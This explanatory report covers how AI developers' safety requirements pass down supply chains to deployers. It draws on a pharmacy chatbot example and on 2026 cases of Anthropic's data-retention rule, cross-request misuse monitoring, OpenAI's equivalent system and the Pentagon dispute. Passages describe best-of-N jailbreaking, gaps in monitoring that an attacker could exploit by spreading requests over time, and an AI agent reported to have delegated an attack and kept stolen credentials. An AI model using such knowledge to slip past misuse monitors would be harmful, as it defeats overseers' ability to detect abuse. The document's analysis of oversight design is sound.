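# What happens when AI deployers cannot meet developers' safety requirements

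## How safety requirements pass from developers to deployers

Developers, the organisations that build AI models or systems, usually attach conditions to their use. A developer may forbid some uses, ask customers to keep logs, or insist that a person review the output before anyone acts on it. Conditions that limit the release or use of a model to prevent harm are called safety requirements. Developers rarely carry out these requirements alone, and much of the work falls to deployers, the organisations or teams that put the model to use. A deployer can be a hospital, a retailer, an army, or a launch team inside the developer's own company.

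For some deployers, a developer's requirement is infeasible, meaning that the team responsible for it lacks the technology, staff, time or legal freedom to meet it. The team may then spend more, ask for a change, give up the project, or continue without telling the developer, who may wrongly believe that the safeguard is in place.

In a hypothetical case, a developer licenses a language model (a system that writes text in reply to text) on condition that a trained person check every answer about medicines before a customer reads it. A pharmacy company buys a chatbot for its website from a software firm, which rents access to the model from a large cloud company. Customers type about 3,000 medicine questions a day, many at night.

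### Who can see and change what

The software firm in this case is an integrator, a company that builds a product on someone else's model and passes that product on. The cloud company is a cloud host, which offers the developer's model through its own computing service. The pharmacy company is the deployer.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own training and test results; customer traffic only where contracts allow | The model's behaviour and the licence terms |
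| Cloud host | Accounts, computing load, any logs its contracts permit | Access, storage settings, optional filters |
| Integrator | Its instructions to the model, the documents it feeds in, its own tests | The product, including any screen for a human reviewer |
| Deployer | Its staff, its customers, their complaints | Who reviews answers and when; whether to run the chatbot at all |
| User | The answer | The question, and whether to follow the advice |

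*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a 2026 conference paper by Neumann and Singh, describes a customer-service chatbot divided in much the same way. Each party generally sees and controls only the parts it manages, and typically nobody sees the whole system. Neumann and Singh also imagine an employee who tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A company database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the model writes a crisis response. A moment of stress leads to a formal report, even if no single component is broken. The pharmacy chatbot could go wrong in the same way. If the software firm gives the model an out-of-date leaflet, the developer's tests will not reveal the problem, because they never included that leaflet.

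Real supply chains are less orderly than the table. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records ties among about 9,700 organisations, found through automated searches of news reports, press releases and company blogs. Many of these organisations play several roles at once, and some customers reach a model through an intermediary. ByteDance, for example, is recorded as using OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud. The best-connected tenth of companies have about 80% of the recorded ties between companies. This figure doesn't measure the money involved, and the map leaves out private deals and is densest around the 36 model companies from which the search began. The pattern is still consistent with a market in which a few suppliers serve very many customers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) observes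 that a large business customer can influence its suppliers, while users in general have a limited view of what happens upstream.

How much control the developer keeps also depends on how it delivers the model. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes seven arrangements. At one end, a company builds and runs everything itself. In the middle, the customer's software sends queries to a model that stays under the developer's control, so the developer can enforce its restrictions technically as well as by contract. At the far end, the developer hands over the model or its code and knows much less about what happens afterward. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 of 109,211 models, about 90%, back to 161 originals. The developer of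 one of those originals may have neither a contract with most of the people running models derived from it nor a list of who they are.

### Five forms of requirement

A developer can build a requirement into the model itself. For example, it might train the model to decline questions about doses and refer pharmacy customers to a pharmacist. Companies further down the supply chain then don't have to do anything to meet the requirement, but they can't easily adjust it, and the pharmacy loses answers it wanted to offer. Such limits are seldom absolute. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) describes a team that removed parts of its tooling so that its customers could not easily turn face detection (determining whether something is a face) into facial recognition (identifying whose face it is). A determined customer could still train such a system with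 more effort.

The requirement can instead be a sentence in a usage policy, the contract terms in which a developer lists forbidden uses and conditions on permitted ones. Checking that a customer follows the requirement is harder than writing it. Brown notes that a company supplying a system under contract may have few resources to monitor how the customer uses it. The customer's staff may also not know the terms. In the pharmacy case, the software firm may have accepted the policy, and the pharmacy's managers may never have read it.

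A technical configuration is a setting or software around the model. For example, the software firm could hold every answer that mentions a medicine in a queue until a reviewer releases it. People then don't have to remember the rule, as long as nobody switches the queue off and no change elsewhere stops it from working. Neumann and Singh warn that conflicting modifications by different parties can weaken safety measures.

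Other requirements give people a task. The usual example is human review, in which a person checks an AI system's output or behaviour before it can cause harm. This work grows as the system is used more. If pharmacists spend two minutes checking each answer, 3,000 answers a day take 100 hours, or more than twelve eight-hour shifts. The pharmacy has to account for this time, even if the developer did not calculate it when writing the requirement.

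Last, a developer may supply only information and leave the deployer to act on it. This information usually comes in a model card, which describes a model's training, tests and limits. A card that included the rate at which the model confuses medicines with similar names would help the pharmacy decide which answers to check. However, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections frequently contain general disclaimers, without the test methods, the failures observed or the conditions under which safety gets worse.

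One requirement can take several of these forms as it passes from developer to deployer. The pharmacy rule starts as a sentence in a policy, becomes a queue in the integrator's product, and reaches a pharmacist as a task. It can be lost at any of those steps. If the developer's argument that the model is safe depends on the check, the rule is also an assumption of use, meaning a condition at the place of use that someone other than the developer has to meet.

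### Why a team may fail to comply

Sometimes no available technology can meet a requirement. The pharmacy rule covers every answer about medicines, so the software must first recognise which answers those are. A customer who asks whether grapefruit juice is healthy may need a warning about a heart drug, though neither the question nor the answer names one. A filter that looks for drug names will miss it. The pharmacy could comply by holding back every answer, but its software would then barely function as a chatbot.

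A law or an existing contract can also prevent a deployer from meeting a requirement. Suppose the developer wants records of the reviewed conversations, but the pharmacy has promised its customers that no outside company will store their health questions. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) summarises an industry meeting on software security, where participants said that their organisations mostly protect data sent to language models through isolated environments, legal review and zero-retention policies. Under a zero-retention policy, the developer stores no prompts or outputs once it has processed a request, so a demand for logs directly conflicts with the policy.

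The best evidence on staff, money and time is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" means work on areas such as safety, fairness and privacy. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development, and more than 120 find that even the staff assigned to it often lack the expertise. Start-ups fare worse than large firms. Outside experts, including pharmacists, are expensive and hard to book. More than 100 of the studies found the available guidance, policies and tools too abstract to apply to real products. The review draws largely on interviews and surveys, so its findings mostly reflect what staff say holds them back, and many of those staff build AI systems rather than deploy other companies' models.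 Still, these constraints are ordinary, and a pharmacy would probably face them too.

Lack of time is a separate problem from lack of money, because more money does not always solve it. The pharmacy might have the budget for twelve more pharmacists but be unable to recruit them before a launch three weeks away. Staff in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed said that short deadlines had made their bias tests superficial.

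Being unable to comply differs from refusal, where the team could comply but rejects the requirement. The pharmacy's directors might have enough pharmacists and still object that a licensed pharmacy doesn't need a software company to tell it how to advise customers. A rough test is whether the team would comply if someone else supplied the money, people and time. If so, the problem is inability, and help or a better-designed requirement may fix it. Otherwise, the two sides disagree about who should decide, and extra resources will not settle that.

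It is hard to tell from outside whether a team lacks the resources to meet a requirement or objects to it, since a team that objects has good reason to claim a lack of resources. An engineer told Widder and Nafus about a team that disliked a client's request to track the movements of garment workers. The team never refused, but kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. These engineers were resisting a use they thought harmful, but a team that disliked a safety requirement could do the same, and the developer would see only that the team was busy. The distinction is also sometimes unclear, because a company that says it "cannot" pay for review may mean that the product would no longer make a profit.

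### What can happen to the requirement

The pharmacy may meet the requirement at extra cost, by paying for night shifts. It may get the requirement redesigned so that, for example, pharmacists approve a library of standard answers in advance and the chatbot gives only those. The developer may grant a waiver, a recorded decision to let a deployment go ahead without meeting a requirement, usually for a limited time. Whoever signs the waiver accepts the residual risk, the risk that remains after every other safety measure is in place. The pharmacy may drop the chatbot, or the developer may cut off access. If the developer's only contract is with the software firm, it may have to disconnect all of that firm's customers to reach one pharmacy. If it has released the model for download, it cannot cut off access at all.

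The remaining possibility is that people quietly ignore the requirement, perhaps without anyone deciding to. For example, a pharmacist with 400 answers in the queue might start clicking "approve" without reading them, while the records show full compliance. Staff in some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed similarly feared that limited resources were turning safety and fairness work at their own companies into box-ticking. This outcome is the most likely to mislead the developer, since a redesign or a waiver needs the developer's agreement and an abandoned product at least stops producing answers.

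### Escalation and accountability

An escalation channel is an agreed route for a team to report a requirement it cannot meet to someone with the power to change the requirement or stop the deployment. Being accountable for an outcome means having to explain it, and to put it right or bear the consequences. The person who does a task and the party accountable for it can be different. For example, the pharmacist at the screen checks the answers, but the company that gave one pharmacist 400 answers to check may be the party that should be accountable for the result.

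A problem is escalated only if someone thinks it is theirs to raise. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers and related staff in companies, universities and open-source projects about which harms they saw as theirs to prevent. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that harm could occur, but almost always thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with it. People who made general tools compared themselves to makers of pipe-making machinery, who cannot help it if a customer makes gun barrels. An engineer who had built a translation demonstration from existing components did not accept full responsibility for the underlying framework, and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible for biased output. A technical lead nearer the customer, whose company made virtual-reality products for defence clients, was glad that programme managers kept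 such matters away from engineers.

Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that each team can ignore the insides of the others. This makes for good engineering, but people who work this way also learn to treat everything outside their part as somebody else's concern. Some interviewees, though, lacked the means to act. One had to fill in a form about data storage security that only the IT department understood, and another said nobody had given him any hours for such work. The sample was small, came partly through the researchers' own contacts, and included only one woman. The study also predates the spread of chatbots built on large language models. It is still useful as an account of how a competent, well-meaning team can receive a requirement without anyone taking responsibility for it.

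Deployers need a way to send problems back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them. Brown, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute in the same year, describes several. Customers could report failures to the developer, as programmers file bug reports, and the developer would tell customers when it changed or withdrew a model. That requires a list of customers, which is hard to keep when anyone can download the model. Contracts could also oblige each supplier to accept notice of a fault and remedy it. Brown acknowledges that small deployers may be unable to negotiate such terms with much larger suppliers, and that publishing information does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The paper does not test these routes, and they suit faults in a model better than requirements a deployer cannot meet. A pharmacy can report a wrong dose to get it fixed, but it may well not report an unstaffed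 queue, because that would mean admitting a breach of contract.

Newer work shows some improvement inside companies. Deng and colleagues find that since 2023 more firms have dedicated staff for responsible AI, regular procedures, and internal databases of user-reported incidents. Practices between companies are weaker. For instance, workers who label training data through outside vendors still have few ways to question the labelling instructions, even when they notice that the instructions may introduce bias.

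*No One to Blame* (2026) describes how sharing accountability among several roles, teams or levels of management can leave no one identifiable as answerable for a bad result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that users may never learn of a risk, because a supplier keeps it confidential or is unaware of having created it, or because the risk arises only when the parts are combined. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Laws such as the EU's AI Act make this division in their own ways. In the pharmacy example, the developer would answer for an error rate it knew about but did not disclose, the software firm for a filter that let the grapefruit answer through, and the pharmacy for a queue that nobody was watching at two in the morning.

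## Thirty-day data retention and the firms that could not accept it

In the pharmacy example, a demand for logs conflicted with a privacy promise to customers. Real banks, health organisations and other regulated firms faced the same conflict in June 2026. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had just released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, mostly against misuse in hacking and biology. Customers could use either model only if every prompt (the text a customer sends to the model) and every output was stored for 30 days. The rule took effect on 9 June and made no exception for customers who already had zero data retention.

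### Why Anthropic wanted the data

Anthropic already screened requests one at a time with classifiers, programs that sort harmless from suspicious text. This works if a single request reveals the sender's intent. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the help page that announced the rule, gives examples where it fails. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Without stored data, a classifier has to treat the three-hundredth attempt like the first. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be even harder to spot, because each request may look like ordinary programming work.

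Anthropic later added the theft of customers' credentials to its reasons for retaining data. Someone who steals a bank's access key can send requests that seem to come from the bank, and only a change in the pattern of requests over days or weeks reveals the theft. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

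These examples support storing data for some time, but they don't show how long it should be kept. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had argued only for "a meaningful period of time" and had never justified 30 days. Anthropic's 1 September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse but doesn't say how many attacks stored data helped catch.

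Under the June terms, Anthropic employees could open a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers did this work, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it belonged to a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Anthropic could keep data under these exceptions much longer. Babu reported for Reuters that the company keeps material for up to two years if its classifiers flag a breach of the usage policy.

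### What customers had to configure

Users of Anthropic's consumer plans noticed no difference, since the company already stored their conversations. Organisations with zero retention had to change their settings, and which change they had to make depended on where they bought access.

| Route to the model | What the customer had to do | Where the stored data would be, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
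| Anthropic's own platform | Turn on retention for each workspace that would use the model | With Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | The same | With Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Enable retention for the model | In the customer's AWS environment |
| Google Cloud | Enable retention for the model | In the customer's Google environment |
| Microsoft Foundry | Create a separate Azure subscription | No location given |

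AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers models from several developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic wrote that Bedrock customers' data would stay in AWS, but AWS wrote in its launch announcement that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". A bank could not have told from these statements which company would hold its prompts.

Bedrock also enforced the rule technically. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* lists several settings customers can choose, from storing nothing to sharing data with the model's developer. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked only with the sharing setting, and Bedrock blocked any request from an account set to zero retention. Customers therefore could not agree to the condition and then ignore it. They had to change the setting or do without the model, which is probably one reason the conflict surfaced within days.

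The setting was a new worry for customers' security teams because an engineer with the right permissions could turn on data sharing for a whole account with one command. AWS recorded such changes under a different heading from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing alarms could miss them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS provided a way to block the setting across an organisation, but described it in a subsection of its documentation and didn't announce it. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher whom InfoQ quoted, complained that the new capability "got a megaphone" while the control over it got no mention.

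### Why regulated firms could not comply

With every earlier model on Bedrock, customers' data had stayed inside AWS. The service had passed procurement checks and legal reviews because of that guarantee, InfoQ reported. Now Anthropic would hold the data too, which made it a sub-processor, a further company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. A regulated firm would have to amend its data-protection contracts, update its list of sub-processors and reassess the legal basis for each use of the model. Anthropic later described similar obstacles, saying firms had told it that they must notify all of their own customers about a new data vendor and that they have internal rules on how to store and audit sensitive material.

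More time could have solved some of these problems, because a bank can notify its clients and renegotiate its contracts over several months but not on launch day. InfoQ reported that security teams had no advance notice.

Rules about who may read the material were a harder problem. Customers told Anthropic that tight restrictions apply to legally privileged documents (confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients), non-public information and drug-safety reports. The firms' own staff have the training and clearance to read these, but an Anthropic reviewer generally would not, however careful the review process. Customers could not fix this by spending more on compliance.

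Health data raised a further difficulty because US healthcare organisations need a contract, called a business associate agreement, with companies that handle patient data for them. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ had such an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic, and asked whether Anthropic would offer one through Bedrock. A German user on the same site called the retention rule a deal breaker. Farris added that US authorities might demand the stored data under the CLOUD Act, which can apply to data American companies hold abroad. Reddit comments are weak evidence of how many firms were affected, but the requirement for a health-data agreement is easy to verify.

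Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's retention terms, Babu reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. At the same time, Free Press Journal noted, Microsoft offered the model to business customers through GitHub Copilot and Foundry. As a cloud host, Microsoft could pass the terms on to customers even though it was not yet sure it could accept them for its own confidential data.

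Some organisations could have complied and chose not to. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports this decision and adds that many businesses turned the model down, but gives no number. No law seems to have prevented the foundation from complying, but extra staff or money would not have helped either, because a secret test is worth much less once the company being tested has a copy.

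Firms that did not accept the retention rule could keep using older Claude models under their existing terms. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic did not extend the rule to the latest version of Opus, another of its model lines. For most of these firms, non-compliance meant using a less capable model, which is much easier to bear than losing access altogether.

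### From complaints to a redesign

Bedrock customers had one formal way to raise the problem, which was to contact their AWS account managers. In its June documentation, AWS invited organisations that needed zero retention to do so, and said it would assess each account and model with the developer. Other customers complained on social media. Anthropic then held talks with more than 100 companies, including Mastercard, Visa, Comcast and KPMG.

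The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk could speak for several banks at once. Its members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, and eight of them worked with Anthropic for months. Scott DePasquale, the centre's president, described the result as a definition of what a systemically important bank would need, covering who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when, if ever, a person may look. This gave Anthropic's engineers more specific requirements to build to than a general complaint about privacy would have.

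Anthropic said its talks covered a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Help Net Security cautioned that these were large, self-selected buyers, so their wishes may not represent the market. A small clinic could have had the same legal difficulty but no comparable way to press Anthropic about it. The case fits Brown's warning that small deployers may lack the power to negotiate with large suppliers.

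Anthropic also had commercial reasons to listen. In its August risk report, it predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. Metz reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the company saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt the same policy. OpenAI instead promised on 19 August to keep offering zero retention for its most capable models. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would replace its own rule. OpenAI's promise may have hurried the announcement, but it can't have started the work, because the banks' group had by then been discussing the design for months.

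The replacement wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers a waiver allowing zero retention in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a page on the models subject to the rule, limits the waiver to customers' own internal business applications, though some integrators may offer it to their eligible customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can change or withdraw the waiver, for instance if it finds misuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 31 December 2026 as the waiver's end date on Bedrock.

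Customers with the waiver are still subject to the usage policy and the real-time classifiers, but not to the search across stored requests, which was the whole purpose of the June rule. Anthropic thus accepted some risk for several months, without estimating its size in the announcement. It may reasonably have judged that a few months without the search were safer with eligible customers, who are a selected group, than with the public at large. A sceptic could also take the waiver as a sign that the stored data was less essential than Anthropic had claimed in June.

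Customers outside the programme still have to accept 30-day storage, and Anthropic has loosened some of the wording that protects them. In June, its staff could read a conversation only if it was flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the October version of Anthropic's help page, lists a flag for "potential harm" as only one example of when a review can happen. It also lets Anthropic keep any flagged data beyond 30 days, which the earlier text allowed only for a safety investigation or a legal duty.

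On Bedrock, the terms became more favourable to customers. Under AWS's *Data retention*, as it stood in November, AWS is in charge of both storage and any human review, and shares none of the content with Anthropic. A hospital that already has a health-data agreement with AWS may therefore no longer need one with Anthropic for this purpose. A law firm that can't let any outsider read its files still has a problem, because AWS staff may look at flagged conversations.

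### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers on 23 November as a public beta, an early version that may still change. Suppose a thief steals an access key from a bank that uses the system and, over four days, sends 300 requests that together make up an attack on another company.

The real-time classifiers check each request as it arrives and flag nothing. The system then writes an encrypted safety record to storage that the bank rents from Amazon or Google. The record may include the prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), a Brazilian business magazine article based on Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic and the cloud host delete their temporary copies after the transfer, but the bank must still keep the records for 30 days.

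The bank has custody of the data, holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit logs. But Exame reports that the system stores the records in a protected format that the bank's own staff cannot read directly. Software supplied by Anthropic reads them instead.

That software looks for patterns across the stored requests. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs it in occasional 15-minute scans. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the host operates all the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). When Anthropic announced the system in September, it did not disclose how far back the software looks. This matters in the example because a thief who knew the scans covered only two days could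 spread the same requests over two months.

If the software recognises the attack, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. (The name is confusing, because engineers use "safety case" to mean a written argument that a system is safe.) According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the alert contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the suspicious transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The bank can download it or feed it into its existing security software. Anthropic also receives an alert, which includes data about the activity but none of the content.

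The bank's security staff then review the transcripts without any Anthropic employee taking part, decide whether someone has stolen a key, and report back to Anthropic. Since the staff can't read the safety records directly, they presumably need the bank's own logs of the same conversations or a tool that unlocks the flagged ones.

On Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests sent through the Messages API, the standard interface through which software exchanges text with Claude. According to Exame, this protection does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results, or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a separate Anthropic service for running agents. The omission of Managed Agents is awkward because Anthropic had given misbehaving agents as one of its reasons for monitoring. Microsoft Foundry customers were still waiting for a version when the beta opened.

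### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI reached a similar design without first requiring its zero-retention customers to hand over their data. It previewed Private Safety Processing, which it was then testing with early customers, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some misuse becomes visible only across several interactions, as does some misbehaviour by agents, such as carrying on after a user has told them to stop.

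Customers with zero retention keep the content on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, automated systems search related interactions for patterns and send OpenAI a short signal with the category and severity of the problem. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI promises that none of its employees see customer content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

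The two companies differ most in what happens after an alert. OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to act against the customer, who may then appeal by sharing the relevant conversations. In Anthropic's description, the customer's staff investigate first and report what they found. The more likely mistake with OpenAI's approach is cutting off an innocent customer, such as a security firm whose legitimate tests look like an attack. That firm would have to reveal some of its confidential work to appeal. With Anthropic's approach, a real attack may continue because the customer is slow to investigate.

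OpenAI's terms also vary by route. On Bedrock, AWS stores flagged traffic for most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for zero retention. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS stores all traffic unless the customer has the waiver. Storing only flagged traffic is less intrusive, but it would miss an attack in which every request looked harmless. Both companies cite this kind of attack to justify their new systems.

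Metz reported that OpenAI is also in the early stages of testing what it calls private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them. Under the other arrangements, a customer has to trust OpenAI with the content at least during processing.

### What Anthropic gave up and customers took on

Anthropic kept most of what it had asked for in June, namely 30 days of records and an automated search through them, but it gave up the ability to check the results itself. If the software flags someone at the bank for collecting weaknesses in payment systems, that person could be the thief or one of the bank's own testers. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could have read the conversations and formed an opinion. Now Anthropic has to rely on the bank's answer. It has also promised not to use the content to train its classifiers, so it may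 learn less from the attacks they miss.

Comparing activity across customers probably becomes harder too. Anthropic argued that sophisticated misuse can spread over many accounts. If the thief has keys from three companies, the evidence is now in three separate stores, each with its own encryption keys. Anthropic might still notice a link in the alert data, but it did not explain in its announcement whether or how it would look for one.

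The design works best when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose access key has been stolen, because the customer then has a strong reason to investigate. If the bank's own managers were behind the misuse, the detailed alert would go to the organisation responsible, and Anthropic would have only an outline of the alert. Limiting the programme to eligible organisations makes misuse by customers less likely, but it doesn't help if an attacker gains control of a customer's security systems as well as its access key.

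Customers have to do the human review that they didn't want Anthropic to do, which means staffing the alert queue themselves, as Help Net Security pointed out in September. Anthropic's announcement gives no deadline for reviewing an alert and no estimate of how many alerts a company should expect or how many will be false alarms. If a firm received 20 alerts a day and each took half an hour to check, it would need ten hours of skilled work every day. A large bank already has a security team that can absorb this, but staff at a smaller firm might end up closing alerts without reading them.

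Cost is probably a lesser concern. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud hosts to store, read, write and move the data. Turow expects these fees to be "immaterial" beside a customer's other cloud storage costs, but that is the seller's estimate, and the fees will depend on how heavily a company uses the model.

The companies' own accounts are the only evidence that Anthropic deletes temporary copies, that neither company's staff can read the stored content, and that searching across requests catches attacks the older checks miss. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written before either system was widely available, found that neither company had published an independent audit. It also noted that although employees may be unable to see the data, the companies' software still has to unlock and read it.

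Customers can verify part of this themselves because they control the storage, keys and access logs. Wells Fargo confirmed, in a statement that Anthropic published, that the plan kept the bank's logs in its own environment under its own keys. But Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and the statement predates the beta. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of the original help page, shows that Anthropic had also found support for the June rule. At launch, Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic's openness about data handling. Stripe later helped test the replacement and welcomed the chance to keep its logs in its own AWS environment. Endorsements like these show that a firm accepts a policy's aims, but they don't reliably show whether it would prefer a different policy.

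By early September, neither company had addressed whether a court could demand a bank's 30-day archive in a lawsuit against the AI company, and the answer isn't clear. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention because it had never had their data. The new system leaves a bank holding an archive that would not exist under true zero retention.

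### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government imposed a much stricter limit, an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to InfoQ (2026), it did so after Amazon's security team told the White House about a jailbreak in Fable 5. The order thus had a different cause from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which concerned military uses of Claude.

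To obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) describes a near-total absence of systems for establishing identity around the most advanced models. Like its own customers earlier that week, Anthropic faced a requirement that it apparently could not carry out as written. It turned both models off for everyone and asked AWS to revoke access for all Bedrock users. Teams that had just switched on data sharing had relaxed their privacy settings for a model they could no longer use.

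Customers could not get this limit changed by talking to Anthropic, because only the government could lift it. David Sacks, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return to general release. The government later lifted the order, and the model returned with stronger safeguards that Amazon's testers had helped improve. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, which announced the return to Bedrock, adds that Anthropic had published a scale for rating the severity of reported flaws and commitments on how it would respond to them. The next company to find a jailbreak would at least know how to report it and what response to expect.

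## Limits on military use and the Pentagon's refusal of them

Months before the June suspension, Anthropic had clashed with another part of the US government, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic would not let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed every lawful use. Customers who disliked the 30-day retention rule had complained or done without the model, but the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to national security and told its contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the military.

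### Working under the limits

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the department's work.

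The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive hacking operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds weapons development. But the policy had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for a long time the Pentagon showed no sign of objecting. After 18 months of vetting, it cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects. Outside the talks about usage limits, Anthropic's government customers gave it only positive feedback, and before March 2026 the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concerns about the company.

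### The talks and the orders

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March.

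Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He wrote in January that the proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess the military. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values. The Pentagon could have answered the claim about reliability with test results, but not the claims about values or gaps in the law.

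On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its contracts for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers and that none would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that threatening to use the Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, while threatening the designation implied that it was a danger.

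Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to order this wider boycott.

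The formal designations followed on 3 March. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, Hegseth issued one under section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which applies across federal purchasing, and another under section 3252, a narrower law for the Pentagon's national security systems. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

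Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also stopped using Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Developers usually enforce their usage policies by threatening to cut off customers, but in this case the customer stopped using the developer's product and tried to make the developer's other customers do the same.

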